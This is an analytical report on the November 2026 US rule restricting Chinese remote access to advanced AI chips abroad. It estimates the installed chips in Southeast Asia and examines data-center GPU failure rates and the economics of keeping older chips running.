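The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Saudi Arabia had bought at least 3,000 H100s through King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, for delivery by the end of that year. It gave no figure for the United Arab Emirates beyond "thousands" of Nvidia chips. Nvidia disclosed the same month that it needed licences to sell A100s and H100s to some customers in the Middle East, so the cut-off for those customers came about two months before the October 2023 rule. Some of the Saudi H100s may therefore have arrived under a licence.

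### The rule of November 2026

The latest round of controls took effect on 19 November 2026 and affects far more installed chips. Under one part of it, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the five because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

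The other part concerns customers and applies to data centers in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. American companies aren't exempt from this part. An American cloud company can ship H100s to its own data center in Malaysia without a licence, unless it plans to rent a large share of them to a Chinese company.

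The customer control fills a gap in the October 2023 rule. Since November 2023, Chinese companies have needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent all of them to a Chinese customer. The agency will review applications under the new control case by case, which is more lenient than its presumption of denial for most chips sent to Chinese companies' own data centers abroad.

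The two parts also differ in how much a supplier has to know to violate them. Hogan Lovells notes that the destination-based licence requirements impose strict liability, so a supplier can violate them by an honest mistake. The customer control requires knowledge, but the bureau expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership.

Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers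 with computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of sending Nvidia chips on to China.

### The threshold in chips

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758*

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million TPP | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 |
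| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | about 40,000 | about 300 | about 38 |

SemiAnalysis priced an eight-chip H100 server at $270,000, so 95 servers would cost about $26 million. That is small for a data center, but a Chinese developer could still do useful work just below the limit. The main training stage of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 147 days on 757 H800s running continuously. DeepSeek and MiniMax each needed only 512 H800s for reinforcement learning, so either could rent enough chips for that without its supplier needing a licence.

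Customers could also try to stay below the limit by splitting their orders. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule counts data centers together if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators would apparently stay under the limit at every one. It couldn't easily combine the 3,500 chips for one large training run, but it could use them for experiments or to serve users.

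The rule's introduction is less clear about how to count several customers in one data center. It refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If the limit applies to each customer separately, an operator could supply ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without a licence. If it applies to all of them together, the same operator would be supplying more than nine times the limit. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest, which fits a combined limit better. The firm expects the threshold and the counting method to be important topics in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

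### What owners of installed chips must do

The rule doesn't require owners to switch off their chips, and an owner that keeps using them for the same purpose still needs no licence unless it already supplies Chinese companies above the threshold. An owner's obligations depend on whom its data center serves and whether that changes.

| Situation | Treatment under the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|
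| A data center has no large Chinese customers | The owner can keep using its chips |
| The data center later starts to supply Chinese companies above the threshold | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer needs a licence |
| The data center already supplied them above the threshold before the rule | It must obtain a licence within 90 days "or face future export restrictions" |
| The chips run only commercial recommender systems | The customer control doesn't apply |
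| An owner in one of the five countries sells its chips to another local company | The sale needs a licence, unless the buyer qualifies for the American exemption |

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 to serve local banks. In January 2027 it rents 1,000 of them, totalling 15.8 million TPP, to a Chinese developer. The chips stay in the same racks, but the rule treats the new use as a transfer that needs a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies whether or not the company took part in the original export, so it would need a licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand. If it rented out only 700 chips, or 11.1 million TPP, it would not need one.

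A neighbouring company that has been renting 2,000 H100s to the same developer since 2025 would have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If it continued the service without one, the threatened penalty would be the loss of future shipments.

That threat matters most to a company that plans to expand or to replace its H100s with newer chips. A company that built one data center for a single Chinese tenant and already has all the chips it needs may prefer to keep collecting rent. The bureau could also put an operator on its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive US goods, but this too mainly restricts what the company can acquire later.

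Under the *de minimis* rule, US export law normally exempts foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. According to Morrison Foerster, the customer control removes that exemption for the chips it covers, even after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign server. Chips already on their way when the control took effect can qualify for a conditional 30-day grace period.

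The customer can be hard to identify. A data center's landlord may supply only the building and electricity, while another company owns or operates the servers and a third uses them. The New York Times reported such an arrangement at a data center of the Malaysian group YTL in Johor, the state next to Singapore. The company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, according to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The November rule could make Speedmatrix, as the operator, responsible for a licence, but the landlord might know little about the work.

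### The exemption for recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which products, videos or posts a person is likely to want next. The bureau exempts commercial ones, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because it doesn't think they pose the same national security threat as advanced AI models. The exemption lets a Chinese company keep running a shopping or video app on chips in Singapore or Malaysia.

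The exemption is harder to apply to a company such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops large language models, because the same chips can be used for both. A cluster that ranks videos during busy hours could train a language model at night. The operator can see the servers' electricity use and data traffic, but without technical checks it must largely rely on the customer's account of what the chips are doing.

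If much of the capacity abroad serves recommender systems, the exemption could leave a large share of it outside the new control. No public data show how Chinese companies divide their rented chips between the two kinds of work, and even an honest customer might move chips between the two from month to month as demand changes.

### The dispute over earlier deployments

Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data centers with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators have some good grounds to contest them, including the agency's advice on cloud computing from 2009 and 2014. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in restricted countries. The agency also describes the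 restrictions as new, which suggests that they did not apply before.

The government's case is stronger where a Chinese company controlled the chips themselves. The November 2023 requirement covers advanced chips sent "to or for" a company headquartered in China. If a Chinese developer chose the machines, financed them and used them full-time, officials could argue that the chips were for that developer from the start, even if the invoice named a Singapore company. That argument would be much harder to make about an ordinary cloud provider with many customers. The dispute depends on the facts of each data center as well as on the old advice about cloud computing.

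The government caused some of the confusion. In January 2025 the bureau moved its 2023 licence requirement for the fastest chips into the AI Diffusion Rule, and four months later it said it wouldn't enforce that rule. Some exporters wondered whether they could ship to Chinese-owned data centers in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that the 2023 requirement was still in force. According to Hogan Lovells, the bureau also said that, "until further notice", bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already had.

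Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, pointed out that the guidance doesn't define a bona fide operator. Greenberg Traurig saw a possible sign of stricter enforcement in the bureau's reminder that companies can report their own violations. Because the permission to continue came from guidance, the bureau can also withdraw it with a notice.

The law firm Pillsbury warned that past suppliers remained exposed because the government has five years to bring a case. A shipment in June 2025 could lead to a penalty as late as June 2030. The firm also mentioned the tenth general prohibition, which can make it an offence to use smuggled chips. If a court found the original shipment unlawful, that prohibition could apply to continued use of the chips, and they would not count as pre-control stock.

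### Malaysia's response

The host country has more direct power over installed chips than the United States does, because it regulates the buildings, electricity and companies they depend on. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators on 18 November to follow the new US restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Thai business site PostToday's *มาเลเซียสั่งดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ทำตามกฎชิป AI สหรัฐ หวั่นกระทบการลงทุน* (2026) reports that 117 projects received this message.

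Six days later Malaysia went further and advised data centre operators not to host seven companies on the US blacklist, lease them space or provide them with services, as CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports. The seven include Megaspeed. Two others, the Malaysian companies Speedmatrix and MSFusion, have reported links to Megaspeed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

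The US blacklisting stops these companies from buying more advanced chips, but it doesn't remove the chips they have. Losing their data center space could shut those chips down, at least until the owners found another host. So far, Malaysia has only issued advice. Making that advice a legal requirement could affect installed chips that a threat to block future exports would leave running.

Malaysia has reasons both to cooperate and to hesitate. Under the US rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. But Mustaffa (2026) reports in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion, at about four ringgit to the dollar) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that projects relying on Chinese demand may now be at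 risk.

The Megaspeed case also suggests that enforcement against individual companies can be slow. According to ABC News, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed was still supplying Chinese customers from Southeast Asia in November 2026.

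### Chips that Chinese companies use remotely

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use 1,026,000 H100 equivalents in data centers abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the largest of its four estimates, ahead of those for lawfully imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips, and makes up more than a third of its total for China. The estimate, produced by Aqib Zakaria, is also the most uncertain of the four.

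Zakaria began with clusters that Chinese companies are known or believed to use, and gave each a range of possible sizes. The largest source of uncertainty is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. Zakaria added Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and used tender documents and other reports to estimate capacity in American, European and other Asian data centers. Zakaria then applied a multiplier to raise the total and allow for undiscovered capacity, and combined the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, the technique Epoch AI uses for chip sales.

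The multiplier is the weakest part of the method because, by definition, there is little evidence for its size. If the known clusters added up to a hypothetical 700,000 H100e, a multiplier of 1.2 would give 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. The four major American cloud providers could narrow this range, but none would tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies.

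The estimate may also miss many small deals. Zakaria thinks the least understood part is "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, and reports hearing many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking them for capacity. The estimate may also count capacity that wasn't yet running, because its ranges cover the possible size of clusters and developers often announce a project long before they install all its chips. It dates from April 2026, so it leaves out anything operators added in the seven months before the new rule.

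ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader's objection to the article is more convincing. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same data center, and a developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and training data and receive the results. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a signal needs at least 22 milliseconds to cover the 4,500 kilometres from Beijing to Johor. That delay would hardly matter in a training run that lasts weeks, or to most chatbot users. The reader thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were probably a bigger obstacle.

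The new control does not cover all of the million, because ChinaTalk's figure includes data centers in the United States and the control applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. An American company that rents chips in Texas to a Chinese customer does none of these things.

### What was already installed in the five countries

There is no official count of the advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil on 19 November 2026. Company records and press reports give figures for some clusters and purchases:

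| Country | Evidence | Amount | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani Cloud | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 |
| Indonesia | Cluster used by the Chinese developer INF Tech | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 5,800 |
| Singapore | Nvidia's shipments in the year to January 2025 | under $2.6 billion | at most about 100,000 |
| Brazil | Pégaso, a supercomputer of the oil company Petrobras | 2,016 A100s | 640 |

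The Wall Street Journal reported the Malaysian and Indonesian figures. The Malaysian figure is for a planned purchase, and the chips may not all have arrived before the rule. In Indonesia, the telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks with 72 chips each, and INF Tech rented them. Even this modest cluster's TPP is more than seven times the rule's threshold. Pégaso totals only about 10 million TPP, so Petrobras could rent the whole machine to a Chinese company without exceeding the threshold.

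Analysts can't rely on Nvidia's sales by country to locate its chips, as Singapore shows. Customers billed to Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or about $23.7 billion. But Nvidia said in its annual report that many companies use Singapore as a billing center, and that shipments to the country came to less than 2 percent of revenue. At $25,000 a chip, 2 percent would buy about 104,000 H100s. That is an upper limit, because some of the money paid for other products, and it covers only that year.

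Some chips only passed through the region. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. If each server missing from Malaysia's records held eight H100s and cost $270,000, these servers would contain about 95,000 chips. An estimate based only on deliveries to Malaysia would count those chips as installed there.

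A headline in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* puts Nvidia chip sales linked to a former Megaspeed executive at more than $7 billion, enough to buy 200,000 to 280,000 Hopper chips at $25,000 to $35,000 each. But the headline describes them as sales to China, and investigators suspect that Megaspeed diverted some of its chips there. The figure gives an idea of how many chips one network of buyers could acquire, but not how many stayed in Southeast Asia.

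ChinaTalk's estimate can help estimate the regional total, because it identifies projects in Southeast Asia as the largest part of China's remote capacity. On the assumption that these projects make up 40 to 70 percent of the median, Chinese companies use about 410,000 to 720,000 H100e there. Applying the same shares to ChinaTalk's full range gives 240,000 to 1.26 million. These figures exclude chips in the region that serve only local, American or other customers.

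Investment figures make a total of this size plausible. At H100 server prices, 500,000 H100e would cost about $17 billion. AsiaOne reports that Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and about a sixth of that would pay for the chips. However, much of the money goes into land, buildings and power equipment, and some is for projects that developers haven't finished.

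The best rough estimate for the five countries is therefore several hundred thousand H100e, probably mostly in Malaysia. The total could exceed a million if ChinaTalk's higher figures are right. Even 500,000 would be slightly more than the 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk counts as China's lawful imports. Thailand and Brazil probably add little, but the evidence for both is limited.

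## How fast data-center chips fail

Once a round of export controls stops deliveries, the number of old chips in use falls at the attrition rate. Published failure rates range from less than 1 to about 30 per 100 chips a year. Much of that spread arises because sources define failure differently.

### Interruptions, faults and dead chips

A job interruption occurs when a program running on many chips stops and has to restart from its last saved state. The cause may be a chip, a cable, a disk or a software bug. A repairable fault is a problem in a chip or its connections that operators can clear, for example by resetting the chip, restarting the server or refitting a loose card. A chip is permanently dead only when such repairs fail. Interruptions and repairable faults delay work, but only dead chips reduce the installed base.

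Data from Meta show how far apart these counts can be. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of records from two of the company's research clusters, which had about 16,000 and 8,000 A100s. To calculate a failure rate, they looked at jobs on more than 128 chips. They counted a failure when a server stopped responding, or when a job crashed and an automatic check found a serious fault at about the same time. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days and the smaller one 2.34. Each server holds eight chips, so the larger cluster's annual rate per chip was

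*6.50 ÷ 1,000 × 365 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.30*

That is about 30 failures per 100 chips a year, compared with about 11 in the smaller cluster. If every failure had destroyed a chip, the larger cluster would have lost nearly 5,000 A100s in a year.

Network links and file systems were among the main causes of these failures, many of which had nothing to do with the chips. The larger cluster's rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per thousand server-days, mostly for temporary reasons. A driver bug caused many failures in late 2023, but a software update fixed it, which would not have happened if the chips had worn out. A few servers with bad network links caused a spike in the summer of 2024.

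The engineers also compared how often technicians swapped chips, which is closer to a count of dead chips. The larger cluster's swap rate was about three times the smaller one's. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier workloads may explain the difference. If so, two owners of the same chip model could lose chips at quite different rates.

### The Llama 3 interruptions and the 9 percent estimate

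The most widely quoted figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 47 were planned. The other 419 had these causes:

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 |
| The chip's main memory | 72 |
| Other parts of the chip, including its internal memory and helper processor | 48 |
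| Software bugs | 54 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 |
| Other or unknown | 30 |

The original table gives the 148 faulty-chip interruptions as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 of 419 is 35 percent.

Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for Tom's Hardware, used the first two rows to estimate an annual failure rate:

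*(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09*

Shilov concluded that about 9 percent of the chips would fail each year and 27 percent within three years. Multiplying the annual rate by three slightly overstates the loss, because fewer chips remain to fail each year. Compounding the rate gives about 25 percent.

The larger problem is that the calculation counts every interruption as a dead chip. A memory error can stop a training run even if the chip works normally after a reset, and one unreliable chip can cause several interruptions. Shilov notes that the faulty-chip category also includes failed links between chips. Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and automated systems handled the other interruptions. Some of those chips may still have been dead, since an automated system can move a job to a spare server and leave the faulty one for a technician. But it is unlikely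 that all 220 interruptions ended with a dead chip, so 9 percent is better read as a high estimate for new H100s. The 54-day record is also too short to determine whether the rate rises as chips age.

### Replacement rates for A100s and H100s

Counts of replaced chips are much lower. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, a research system at the University of Illinois with both A100s and H100s.

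| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Average hours between errors, per server | 154 | 292 |
| Errors in the chip's helper processor | 3,857 | 3 |
| Average years between uncorrectable memory errors, per chip | 32 | 10 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements per 100 chips a year | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Delta's operators replaced one A100 for about every 3,700 critical errors. Most of the other errors were disruptive but temporary. For example, when the helper processor failed, the chip usually stopped responding until someone reset it or restarted the server. One such incident took a server out of service for 23 hours but did not destroy the chip.

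The replacement rates don't show that H100s fail faster than A100s, because they are based on such small counts. The 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 0.1 to 0.9 replacements per 100 chips a year for the A100s and 0.1 to 3 for the H100s.

The two chips differ more clearly in their types of fault. The H100s had few hardware errors outside their memory, but they had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per chip as the A100s. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100s' larger memory, 96 gigabytes compared with 40. Both chips can replace faulty rows of memory with spare ones, but the H100 has no more spares than the A100. During the study, H100s ran out of usable spares eight times, while the A100s never did. Both H100 replacements followed memory faults. Running out of spares could become a cause of ageing, because a chip can't restore the spare rows it has used.

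*TrainMover* (2024) cites a paper on a system called Aegis as finding that H100s ran twice as long between failures as A100s, close to the ratio on Delta. This comparison is weak evidence about how long H800s will last. Delta's H100s share a module with an ordinary processor, and Cui and colleagues think this integration prevented many hardware errors. The H800s that DeepSeek describes are in conventional eight-chip servers.

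Delta's figures may also understate how many chips a company would lose if it ran them hard around the clock. Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, and the researchers observed the H100s for less than five months.

### Nearly seven years of failures on Titan

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, provides a much longer record. It ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X accelerators, one in each computing node. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed more than 100,000 chip-years of operation. It used survival analysis, which estimates the share of units still working at each age and can include units that had not failed when observation ended.

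Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan had about one failure a week in its first two years, while its operators had expected one a day. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the peak the machine lost an average of 12 nodes a day. If sustained for a full year, the early rate would have affected 0.3 percent of the accelerators and the peak rate 23 percent.

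The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that carried the chip, not in the chip itself. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, identify the failing parts as resistors. They examined 19,319 accelerators installed before 2016 for two types of failure that often led to replacement. The server lost contact with the accelerator in 1,127 cases, and the memory had an error it could not correct in 3,093. The other 15,099 accelerators had no recorded failure of either type. Many of the failures occurred when the accelerators were about three and a half years old.

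These 4,220 failures amount to roughly 4 per 100 chip-years over the life of the machine. Accelerators installed later had few failures, so counting them would hardly change the total. The failure rate was below this average in the early years and far above it in the period that followed.

Heat made a large difference. Each Titan cabinet had three stacked cages, and cold air came in at the bottom. Min and colleagues found that accelerators in the top cage failed sooner than those below, and that cabinets near a wall did worse than those near open space. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, also found lower survival in the top cage.

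In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke read survival rates for the coolest cage from a graph in the Oak Ridge study. More than 95 percent of the accelerators there were still working after three years. After six years, survival was above 90 percent in the best positions and just over 60 percent in the worst. These rates correspond to annual losses of about 1.7 and 8 percent for the same product in the same machine.

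Titan's history shows that a few years of reliable operation don't guarantee a long life, because a shared defect can stay hidden until thousands of units reach the same age. Titan's resistor defect is weak evidence about A100s or H800s, which are different products and use more power.

### The claim that chips last one to three years

Shilov's article also popularised a far more pessimistic estimate from an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company, who expected data center chips to last one or two years under heavy use and three at most. Cloud companies typically keep their chips 60 to 70 percent busy, according to the article. Shilov could not verify the person's identity but thought the claim plausible because modern chips give off 700 watts or more.

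Goedecke traced the quotation to an October 2024 social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor. The post appears to show an interview from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders for their opinions. Goedecke argues that such interviews reward people for sounding confident, and that someone who knew Google's failure rate would probably have given it. The quotation reads like a guess, because the speaker says "I think" before giving the three-year limit.

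Operators' statements suggest that chips last longer. Google has said that some of its own AI chips, called TPUs, were still running at full utilization after eight years. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said at a Cisco conference on 3 February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server and was sold out of them, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026).

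Garman's remark was about servers, so AWS may have replaced failed chips inside them. Goedecke says AWS may have kept a stock of unused A100s for this purpose. But Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and, by Goedecke's account, stopped making it in 2024. If A100s lasted three years at most, AWS would have needed an enormous stock of spares, because it would have had to replace almost every chip in its oldest servers to keep them all in service.

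Delta's records are better evidence than any executive's statement. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s during the 895-day study. If the chips had lasted only one or two years, most would have failed in that time. Delta's lighter use could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

Epoch AI assumes in its sales database that chips typically last three to six years. The evidence from AWS and Titan is compatible with the upper half of that range but doesn't support three years as a normal limit on how long the hardware can work. Owners may still retire working chips earlier because newer ones are cheaper to run.

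### Survival at different loss rates

If a cohort loses the same share of its working chips each year, the fraction that remains is

*share still working = (1 − annual loss rate) ^ years*

At 9 percent, for example, 0.91⁵ is 0.62, so 62 percent of the chips still work after five years.

| Annual loss | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years | Time until half have failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
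| 2% | 94% | 90% | 85% | 34 years |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 66% | 14 years |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 47% | 7 years |

A loss rate between 2 and 5 percent is the most reasonable assumption for lawfully bought A100s and H800s. Two percent is above the measured replacement rates on Delta and close to the rate in Titan's best-cooled positions. Five percent is slightly above Titan's average, which includes the defective cards. The 9 percent row is a pessimistic case.

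The last column is useful mainly for comparing the rates. Nobody has operated AI chips for 34 years, and parts that rarely fail early on may wear out together later. A cohort of chips could lose 1 percent a year for three years and then 15 percent a year for two, as might happen with a delayed defect like Titan's. It would have 97 percent of its chips left after three years but 70 percent after five, fewer than if it had lost a steady 5 percent a year.

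### Chips sold to China before October 2023

By December 2026, the A100s that China bought lawfully were about five years old on average, and the A800s and H800s about 3.7 years old. Applying the three loss rates to ChinaTalk's sales estimates gives the approximate number that still work:

| Annual loss | A100s, of 198,000 | A800s, of 121,000 | H800s, of 116,000 | All three | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
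| 2% | 179,000 | 112,000 | 108,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 5% | 153,000 | 100,000 | 96,000 | 350,000 | 176,000 |
| 9% | 123,000 | 85,000 | 82,000 | 290,000 | 148,000 |

Even at an annual failure rate of 9 percent, around two thirds of the original 217,000 H100e remains. The 2 and 9 percent rows differ by 52,000 H100e, less than half the computing power of the H800s alone. Lawful sales ended in October 2023, so if no chip lasted more than three years, almost none of this stock would still work.

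These estimates assume that owners started using the chips soon after buying them and have not retired any that still work. They also include working chips in servers that can't run. The A100s are well past the age at which many of Titan's accelerators failed, while the average H800 has just reached it.

### Spare parts, cooling and vendor support

A shortage of spare parts can cost an owner more capacity than the dead chips themselves. When a health check failed on one of Meta's A100 servers, the scheduler took all eight chips out of service until technicians had fixed the problem. If chips fail independently at 5 percent a year, 77.4 percent still work after five years, but the chance that all eight in a server do is

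*0.774⁸ ≈ 0.13*

Without repairs, about 13 percent of the servers would be complete. The share would be 45 percent at a 2 percent loss rate and 2 percent at a 9 percent loss rate. Owners can avoid most of this loss by moving working chips from incomplete servers into others, or by running smaller jobs on the chips that remain. This is easier for a large owner, which has more servers to draw on.

Titan's operators had trouble getting parts even without export controls. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X by the time the defect appeared and had not planned enough spares for so many failures. By July 2017, the laboratory had obtained replacements for about 9,500 of the 18,688 accelerators. Supplying a Chinese owner with a replacement A100 or H800, new or used, would also require a US licence.

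Better cooling could offset some of these difficulties. Failure rates within Titan's coolest cage ranged from 1.7 to 8 percent a year, almost as wide a range as in the survival table. Temperature may not explain all of that variation, but an owner that keeps its chips cool and runs them less intensively can probably make them last longer. A company that packs chips into a poorly cooled building could lose them much faster than AWS or a university does.

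Nvidia also helped Titan by building a model that used each unit's age, position and exposure to heat to predict which would fail. At the peak of the problem the model was more than 90 percent accurate, so the laboratory could use its limited replacements where they mattered most. An owner without Nvidia's support would have to find the pattern in its own records, and software faults could also last longer. Meta, for example, relied on a driver update to fix one common error in its A100s' helper processors.

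Chips that have become unreliable can still do useful work. Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 of Titan's new accelerators would average 57 hours between failures, compared with 11 hours on 4,000 old ones. They changed the scheduling system to give large jobs more of the new accelerators and send small jobs to the old ones. The owner of an ageing A100 cluster could similarly use the most reliable chips for training and the others to answer users' requests, because a failure while answering requests interrupts the work of only a few chips.

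## When old chips are retired, resold or repaired

Owners also switch off chips that still work, because a data center's electricity and rack space are limited and newer chips do more with both. For each watt of rated power, an A100 performs about 1.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second, an H100 about 2.8 trillion and a B200 about 5 trillion. The gap per rack is wider. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 system holds 72 chips with the computing power of about 180 H100s, while a rack with four eight-chip A100 servers has the computing power of about 10 H100s.

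A chip's economic life is the period in which running it earns or saves more than the cost of its power, space and upkeep. That period can end long before the hardware fails, but it can last as long as the hardware if the chip is hard to replace.

### The break-even calculation

Running a chip is worthwhile as long as

*rent per hour × share of hours rented > hourly cost of power, space and upkeep*

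The condition excludes the purchase price because the owner has already paid it. A company that uses its own chips can substitute the cost of renting the same capacity elsewhere.

The figures for an A100 in late 2026 are roughly these:

- Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, gives one American provider's October list price as $1.38 an hour.
- Customers were renting 90 percent of the A100 capacity on offer in September, according to Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a study by a company that tracks rental prices.
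- Nvidia's eight-chip A100 server draws about 4,200 watts, or 525 per chip. Adding an assumed 30 percent for cooling gives 0.68 kilowatts.
- Space in a data center costs about $0.36 per chip-hour, by the estimate of Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*.
- If 5 percent of the chips need a $2,800 repair each year, upkeep averages $140 per chip, or $0.02 an hour. That is the top price one Chinese repair firm charges, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story.

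| Per hour | Electricity at $0.05 per kilowatt-hour | Electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| Space | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| Upkeep | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Total cost | $0.41 | $0.48 |
| Income at 90 percent occupancy | $1.24 | $1.24 |
| Surplus | $0.83 | $0.76 |
| Occupancy needed to break even | 30% | 35% |

The A100 earns between two and a half and three times what it costs to run. Tripling the price of electricity reduces the surplus by only 7 cents, and the price would have to exceed $1.20 per kilowatt-hour to eliminate it, so space matters more than electricity. The calculation leaves out staff and sales costs, which weigh more heavily on small owners.

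Some owners charge far less. On 14 November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed an A800 at $0.47 an hour on Vast.ai, a marketplace where chip owners set their own prices. At 90 percent occupancy, that chip would earn an average of $0.42 an hour, which is about the break-even point. The cheapest A100 on the same site cost $0.53 an hour, roughly double its price a week earlier. These prices are volatile and come from a handful of offers, so they are a poor guide to the wider market.

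### Replacing chips when power is limited

An owner may remove a profitable A100 because something else would earn more in its place. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes how a provider short of power can either keep its old chips or use the same electricity for new ones that bring in several times the revenue.

A B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and an A100 at 400, so one B200 uses about as much power as 2.5 A100s. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200's rent at $9.52 an hour in late November. Suppose a B200 costs $50,000 with its share of the server, and the owner spreads that over five years:

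- 2.5 A100s yield a surplus of 2.5 × $0.83 = $2.08 an hour.
- A B200 at 90 percent occupancy earns $8.57. Running it costs about $1.03 and buying it $1.14, which leaves $6.40.

Replacement would triple the owner's surplus, before interest on the purchase. It would still pay if the B200's rent fell by half, to about $4.70. But owners have kept their A100s, partly because they couldn't get enough new chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in early 2026 that customers had booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

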